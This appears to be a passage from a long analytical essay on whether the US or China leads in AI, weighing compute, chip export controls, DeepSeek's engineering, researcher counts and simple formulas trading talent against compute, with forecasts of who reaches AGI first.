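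Chinese models are also popular because they are cheap. In July 2026 they accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models, according to Akimitsu. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who care more than most about price, and many large businesses buy directly from the American companies.

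### Money, chips and electricity

The US has far more money and computing power for AI, while China has more electricity:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Computing power, 2025 | about 10 times China's | |
| Electricity, 2025 | 4,430 terawatt-hours | more than 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Share of top conference authors working there, 2025 | 34% | 41% |

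The American investment figure is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Quartz notes that the Chinese figure greatly understates total spending because it leaves out government investment funds. Both figures leave out what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue. Even if China's real total were five times the reported figure, the US would still have invested more than four times as much as China.

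The ten-to-one ratio in computing power is a rough estimate from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post. The American total has grown quickly since. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Electricity could become a problem for the US. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant waits about five years for a connection to the grid, and that data centres may use between 6.7 and 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. China's annual electricity use grew by nearly 3,000 terawatt-hours between 2020 and 2025, about two thirds of what the US generates in a year. But AI also needs chips, and China's shortage of chips is currently much worse than the US's shortage of power.

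### What researchers can't do without compute

A company needs compute for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter the model uses takes about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. The total is therefore roughly

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

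Training a model with twice as many parameters on twice as much text takes four times as much compute. A company that can't get more chips has to train for longer, make a smaller model or find a more efficient method.

Finding such a method also takes compute, because nobody can reliably tell from theory which ideas will work. Researchers test ideas on small models and then on larger ones, since many that improve a small model don't improve a large one.

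A shortage of compute therefore hurts experiments even more than the final training run. Suppose one company has 10 units of compute a year and its competitor has 1. If each uses half a unit to train a model, the first has 9.5 units left for experiments and the second has 0.5, so a tenfold advantage in compute becomes a nineteenfold advantage in experiments. The second company could hire twice as many top researchers, but they would spend much of their time waiting for chips, as Japan's meteorologists waited for a fast computer in the 1950s.

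It could also train a smaller model, or let its competitor do the experiments and copy what worked. Chinese companies do some of both.

### American controls on chip exports

In October 2022 the US barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips, and a year later the US barred sales of the H800 too. Separate rules restrict sales of the machines China would need to make comparable chips.

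The US has since loosened this policy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is much better than anything Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2025, but the rule did not cover the newer Blackwell chips. The Chinese government has at times discouraged companies from buying American chips, to help its own chip makers.

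Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. With strict export controls and no smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the US allowed sales of one of the Blackwell chips, it would fall to about 2. The government has approved sales of an older chip, so the real effect is probably smaller. If these projections are roughly right, US export policy can change the ratio of compute between the two countries far faster than universities can change the ratio of scientists.

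It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of an American policy. But Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the frontier throughout. Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, so the controls no longer prevent a Chinese company from training a competitive model.

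Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap is mostly between four and eight months. The gap is probably smaller than the estimate partly because Chinese engineers are skilled and partly because it takes fewer resources to follow than to lead. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, five months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. By then, Moonshot's engineers knew that such a model was possible and had read a great deal of published research on how to make one.

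Some companies may also have copied more directly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, so distillation from Claude is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's success.

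### DeepSeek

People who argue that talent can replace compute most often cite DeepSeek. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Stanford found that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February.

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang had co-founded and that used AI to trade shares, so the company did not need outside investors. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first export controls, which gave DeepSeek more chips than almost any other Chinese startup when Liang set it up in 2023.

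DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months to train V3, the model on which R1 is based. The company put the cost of the final run alone at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars. That figure would include chips that DeepSeek could use for many other models and experiments, so the two are not directly comparable.

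DeepSeek's engineers saved compute in several ways:

- **Using only part of the model at a time.** V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided into many small "experts", but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the formula above, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much.
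- **Less precise arithmetic.** Much of the training used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which the chips can process about twice as fast.
- **Hiding delays between chips.** The H800's connections are slow, so the engineers arranged for chips to calculate while data was still on its way.
- **Compressing the model's memory.** V3 stores a shortened record of the text it has already read, which makes it cheaper to run.

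R1 then learned to reason by trial and error on problems, such as mathematics questions, whose answers a computer can check.

This was excellent engineering, and the slow connections of the H800 gave DeepSeek a strong reason to do it. But Google researchers had already divided language models into experts in 2017. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and Epoch AI's data provides some support for this. R1 took about 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 139.3 on the index, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 and scored 139.6. R1 came out more than six months earlier, so DeepSeek may have been ahead for a while. A fuller comparison is impossible because American companies rarely publish their training compute.

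### The people who built DeepSeek's models

Commentators often describe DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, but this is an exaggeration. Zegart and Johnston looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote its first five papers. They repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution (2026) after two more papers:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
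| Careers wholly in Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |

Most of the 49 researchers with American experience in the first study had spent just one year in the US. The company's core researchers seem more international than the rest. Of the 31 who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers in Chinese institutions.

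The data contain some obvious mistakes. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a research catalogue that can confuse people with the same name. Their 2025 study lists a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company among the current employers of the authors it tracked. It also says Liang moved back and forth between China and the US, although he studied at Zhejiang University and has made his career in China. Such errors give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share of home-grown authors may be higher than 53.5 percent. Some of the authors labelled data or worked on the business side, so not all of them are scientists.

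DeepSeek's work suggests that a Chinese company could hire enough good people at home to build a model close to the frontier, which few people outside China expected in 2023. Zegart and Johnston use citations to argue that its researchers were more experienced than news reports implied. In 2025 its 31 core authors had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 researchers credited on a paper on OpenAI's o1 model. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors, which is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's full list, was 249.

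DeepSeek has not closed the gap since then. When CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, it was about eight months behind, even though the company had become famous and could hire almost anyone in China. Talent made up for some of the missing compute, but it probably could not put China ahead, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can apply them to many more chips.

### Britain, Canada and France

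Britain, Canada and France all had leading researchers in deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI. None of the three now has a domestically owned company at the frontier. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* lists one notable model from each in 2025, compared with five from South Korea.

Canada has the best claim to have started the current AI boom. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding work on neural networks in 2004, when the subject was unfashionable. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained their network on two graphics cards made for video games, so they did not need expensive equipment. Google bought their three-person company for $44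 million the next year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. In Montreal, Yoshua Bengio helped start Element AI, which an American software company bought in 2020. Cohere, in Toronto, is still independent, but it focuses on tools for businesses and has no top-ranked model.

Britain's leading AI company was DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million and covered its losses for years, which few British investors would have done. In 2019 Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. It merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which still has its head office in London and makes the Gemini models.

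Whether Britain counts as building frontier models depends on whether ownership or location matters more. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro under both the US and Britain in one table and under the US alone in another. Britain should get part of the credit in a measure of where good research happens, but the US government is in a much stronger position to regulate Google or take control of its chips.

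France trained Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He spent most of his career in the US, but he persuaded Facebook to open a laboratory in Paris in 2015. Two researchers from that laboratory and one from DeepMind founded Mistral AI in 2023. Mistral is still French, and its largest outside investor is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which put in €1.3 billion in 2025. Mistral's Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. R1 had scored 139 four months earlier, and OpenAI's best model at the time scored 147.

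The three countries probably fell behind because frontier research became so much more expensive. Two graphics cards were enough in 2012, but by 2026 a leading company needed tens of billions of dollars a year. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the US and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Many of Europe's and Canada's researchers still work in London, Paris, Toronto and Montreal, often for American companies.

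### Applying the three questions

Which country has the most top AI researchers depends on which researchers one counts. In 2019, before the first widely used language models, China had produced more of them than the US, but far more worked in the US. By 2025 slightly more worked in China, at least among conference authors, although Stanford HAI still finds more AI researchers and developers in the US than in any other country.

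US companies lead in AI. A forecast made in 2019 from the number of top AI researchers each country produced would have favoured China, and so far it would have been wrong. A forecast from the number working in each country would have correctly favoured the US. But the US also had far more private investment, the largest internet companies and the best access to chips, so its lead is weak evidence that talent was the cause.

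The order of the countries behind the US is more informative than the US lead. Canada and Britain had more of the pioneers of deep learning than China did, as well as good universities and stable governments, yet China has overtaken both. China had more engineers, but it also had large technology companies that could pay for chips and data without selling themselves to Google. The strongest evidence for the importance of talent is that China has come close to the US with perhaps a tenth of the compute. This supports the weak version of the claim, though Chinese companies succeeded partly because they could follow American research.

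## Talent-based forecasts of who will reach AGI first

Chinese companies have come close to the American frontier partly by following it, but they would have to overtake American companies to reach AGI first. Most forecasters agree that China has more engineers and the US has more chips. They disagree about which matters more, and about whether either matters as much as how the two countries are run. Nobody has built AGI yet, so only shorter-term predictions can be checked, such as how far Chinese models would be behind American ones.

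### Forecasts that favour China

The forecast that relies most on numbers comes from a 2024 comment on Barnard's article. The commenter used Hsu's calculation to argue that if AGI was more than five to ten years away, China would probably reach it first. That much time has not passed, so the forecast can't be judged yet.

Hsu relied less on numbers when he discussed AGI himself. After a trip to China in 2024, he described a "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors that China would not fall far behind, and cited government plans for chips, data centres and power. He thought the US had restricted chip sales because it wrongly expected AGI very soon. So far, China has not fallen far behind.

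In August 2024, the Washington think tank ITIF made a bolder prediction in *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World*. The report pointed to state funding for promising companies and to the quality of Tsinghua University's work, citing a controversy over whether a Stanford team had copied it. "May soon" is too vague to score strictly. Two years later, China employs more of the top conference authors, but American companies still make the best models.

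In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says he used to think China was better placed in the long run. It had more researchers, more electricity and better plans for using AI across its economy, and its one great weakness was chips. He now gives that weakness more weight because the gap in compute keeps widening and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to American ones. He puts the American lead at six to nine months in models and about seven to one in compute.

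### Forecasts that put compute first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated talent as an important but temporary advantage in Situational Awareness (2024). Western companies employed much of the key talent, and he thought their better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought China could easily steal those algorithms, gaining the results of top researchers without employing them, and then win by building power stations and data centres faster.

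Aschenbrenner was right about power. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and the US has added about 200. But Aschenbrenner also expected industrial construction, rather than chips, to limit the largest clusters. So far, chips have been the limit for China.

Lennart Heim predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He thought this would matter less than it seemed, because the US would still have far more total compute to put AI to use. Chinese models did not catch up that year, according to Epoch AI's index. Adamson, Khan and colleagues concede in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China produces more science and engineering doctorates than the US, generates far more electricity and has the same access to public data. They still consider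 chips America's main advantage.

Forecasters who agree about compute can differ a lot about how large a lead it gives. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage at five to one but forecasts that China will be only three to six months behind, because no single company has more than a fraction of its country's chips. Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The measured gaps, mostly four to eight months, are closer to the AI Futures Project forecast.

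The AI Futures Project adds that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the US does. That would be difficult now. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. If they put all of it into one project, that project would have about as much computing power as the low estimate for OpenAI.

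Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with China close to the frontier. Which one happens depends mainly on chip controls, on stopping distillation and on how quickly democracies adopt AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in chip controls and in stopping distillation.

### Institutions and unproven ideas

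Barnard wrote in *China-AI forecasts* that China was very unlikely to mount a meaningful challenge without political reform. China has not reformed, yet its models are now only months behind the best. He was wrong if that counts as a meaningful challenge, but he may still be right if only reaching AGI first would count.

Barnard reasoned from China's average income, which weakened his argument. A commenter pointed out that eight coastal provinces and municipalities, with 480 million people, produce half of China's GDP. Their income per head was about $18,000, roughly the threshold for a rich country. DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou, in one of those provinces. Another commenter predicted that China would have its own AGI within about a year of an American company building it, or two to four years if the key ideas somehow stayed secret. Events so far fit that forecast better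 than Barnard's.

*Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, an older forum post, was more cautious. It gave 70 percent confidence that the US was "much more likely" to build transformative AI first if that happened within 5 to 15 years. As a reader objected, this differs from a 70 percent chance that the US would be first, so the forecast will be hard to score even once the outcome is known.

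The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in November 2024 that China has the people but won't let them take big risks. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposts the comments. Gwern was summarising Hsu, who had said that Chinese science rewards safe work that others will cite. On Gwern's reading, nobody in China would spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic approval from the top of the government. China would let the Americans prove that AGI was possible and then build it more cheaply.

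After a reader complained that this distorted Hsu's views, Hsu made some corrections. He said that China does pursue "very obvious wins", including AI, in a coordinated way, with government and industry planning together to stay at the frontier. But something is obvious only after someone has shown that it works, so even Hsu's corrected account describes a country that is better at following than at going first.

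Chinese scientists lead mainly where research is already converging, and Chinese AI companies have mostly followed American ones. This is consistent with the idea that caution keeps them from making large bets. But a company that can't buy enough chips for a billion-dollar experiment can't make such a bet, so outsiders can't easily tell caution from a shortage of compute. The German bomb project is a clearer precedent because a lack of resources doesn't explain why nobody tried the decisive calculation, which its physicists could have done with pencil and paper.

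### How many researchers would offset the American lead in compute

A simple formula shows how much weight a forecast must put on talent to favour China. Suppose that the speed of research depends on the number of researchers, R, and the amount of compute, C:

speed = R^a × C^(1−a)

The number a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3, 1 percent more researchers makes research 0.3 percent faster, and 1 percent more compute makes it 0.7 percent faster.

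Wang's estimate gives the US seven times as much compute. Of the top conference authors in 2025, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the US. China therefore moves faster only if (41/34)^a is greater than 7^(1−a). Taking logarithms gives

a > ln 7 / (ln 7 + ln(41/34)) = 1.95 / (1.95 + 0.19) = 0.91

Researchers would have to matter about ten times as much as compute. Counting different people changes the answer completely:

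| Who counts as talent | China's lead | Threshold for a, compute 7 to 1 | Threshold for a, compute 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top conference authors working in each country | 1.2 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top conference authors with a first degree from each country | 4.4 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Hsu's estimate from the two populations | 30 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

If a is between 0.36 and 0.91, a forecaster using Hsu's ratio would pick China, but one counting people at work would pick the US. The 2019 count of people at work would not have favoured China at any value of a, because the US was ahead in both researchers and compute.

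We can roughly estimate *a* from the share of research spending that goes to staff. A company that spends its money well will hire until another dollar of salary does as much for research as another dollar of chips, and at that point the formula makes *a* equal to the staff share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. The share may well have fallen since, because spending on compute has grown fast.

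If a is one third, a country with a seventh of the compute needs 7², or 49, times as many researchers to keep up, which is more than even Hsu's ratio. But if the American compute lead is only five to one, as the AI Futures Project thinks, China would need 25 times as many, and Hsu's ratio would put it slightly ahead.

The formula leaves out what each country learns from the other, which is a large part of how China has kept up. With a at one third and the count of people at work, the formula implies that Chinese research moves at 29 percent of the American speed, so Chinese models would have fallen further behind every year. Instead, the gap has stayed at several months since 2023. The formula would fit better if the leading companies managed to keep their methods secret.

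### Whether researchers can replace compute

The formula also assumes that extra researchers can always make up for lost compute at the same rate. If a is one third, a company that loses half its compute can keep its speed by quadrupling its number of researchers, and it can repeat this until it has almost no compute left. That is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is exactly 1 in the formula above. If it were above 1, a company with enough people could manage with very little compute. If it were below 1, a shortage of either input would eventually limit progress, however much there was of the other. At 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

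Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests substitution is easy.

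They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58. Larger models need larger experiments, so they also counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company could run. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

The difference is enormous for a forecast. The table gives China's speed as a percentage of America's, with a sevenfold American lead in compute and researchers given a weight of one third:

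| Who counts as talent | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working in each country | 41 | 29 | 14 |
| Authors with a first degree from each country | 104 | 45 | 14 |
| Hsu's estimate | 560 | 85 | 14 |

If the elasticity is 0, China's number of scientists makes no difference, because its compute limits it to a seventh of the American speed. If the elasticity is 2.58, China is slightly ahead even when scientists are counted by first degree.

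Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way. They describe the new result as similar, even though it is below 1 and the original was above 1.

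Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute some teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a formula like the one above to estimate that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about 45 percent more slowly, even if hiring continued as before. This implies that people contribute very little to progress, but the result follows largely from the model's assumptions and is not independent evidence for them.

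### Why the date of AGI matters

The distribution of compute can change quickly, and governments can change it even faster than companies can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November 2026, as American officials and companies cut Chinese developers' access to chips and American models. If the US instead sold China enough chips to bring the ratio down to two to one, the threshold for *a* would fall from 0.91 to 0.79 using the count of people at work, and from 0.57 to 0.32 using the count by first degree.

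A country's pool of able people changes slowly, since anyone who will be a researcher in 2040 has already been born. But the number of them working on AI can change within a few years, as it did in China after 2019. A country with a large population can therefore add AI researchers fairly quickly if it has the universities to train them and the jobs to employ them.

If AGI arrives within two or three years, the chips already installed or on order will matter most, and they favour the US. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may be making its own advanced chips in large numbers. With equal compute, the threshold for a is zero, so any lead in researchers would be enough. The commenter who expected China to win a long race and the US a short one was therefore reasoning sensibly, even if Hsu's numbers are wrong. But China's numerical advantage won't last forever, because its annual births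 roughly halved between 2016 and 2023, which will shrink the supply of new graduates from about 2040.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and they run on chips. A country with more compute can therefore run more AI systems to do research.

Suppose AI systems in the US do a quarter as much research as the country's human researchers. If Chinese systems use equally good models but have a seventh of the compute, they do a seventh as much research as the American systems. Counting the American researchers' output as 1, the US total is 1.25 and the Chinese total is 1.21 + 0.04 = 1.25, so AI offsets China's lead in working researchers. If American systems do as much research as American humans, the US leads by 2 to 1.35. Hsu's 30-to-1 Chinese lead would last until American systems did about 34 times as much research as American humans.

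Even the lowest estimates suggest that AI's contribution has passed a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic report that put the figure at about four. Both rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which may be inaccurate. A better measure would be compute's share of research spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track this share. By the argument from spending, if it rose, *a* would fall.

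Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, disputes this reasoning's assumption that human and artificial researchers are interchangeable. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, the GPT pioneer. Tadepalli finds it implausible that either the students or many copies of a mediocre AI could do this.

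Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Both are necessary, so once AI work is plentiful, the human tasks hold everything up. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human researchers could do alone and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. When AI can do half the tasks, research can then be at most 5.9 times what people would manage alone, no matter how many chips there are. When it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. Since the limit is proportional to L, twice as many human researchers would double it. People would therefore become more valuable as AI improved, until it could do the remaining tasks as well.

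The limit is very sensitive to σ. For half the tasks, it rises from 2 to 59 as σ goes from 0 to 0.83, the range Tadepalli considers. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it may overstate people's importance.

The tasks left to people would probably include deciding which ideas are worth testing. Few researchers are very good at that, so counting thousands of conference authors would be a poor way to tell which country had more of those who are. It is also unclear how long people will be needed for such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution.

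Judging by pay, companies seem to value the best people more than ever. Astral Codex Ten reports that Mark Zuckerberg offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion. Such offers make sense only for companies with a great deal of compute. Someone who makes chips 1 percent more productive is worth $400 million a year to a company that spends $40 billion a year on them, but far less to a company with a tenth of the chips.

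The best researchers therefore have a reason to go where the compute is, and Wang says this helps draw Chinese researchers to the US. If so, a chip shortage drives away some of the people China would need to make up for it. The effect has not stopped China from keeping a growing share of its graduates, though.
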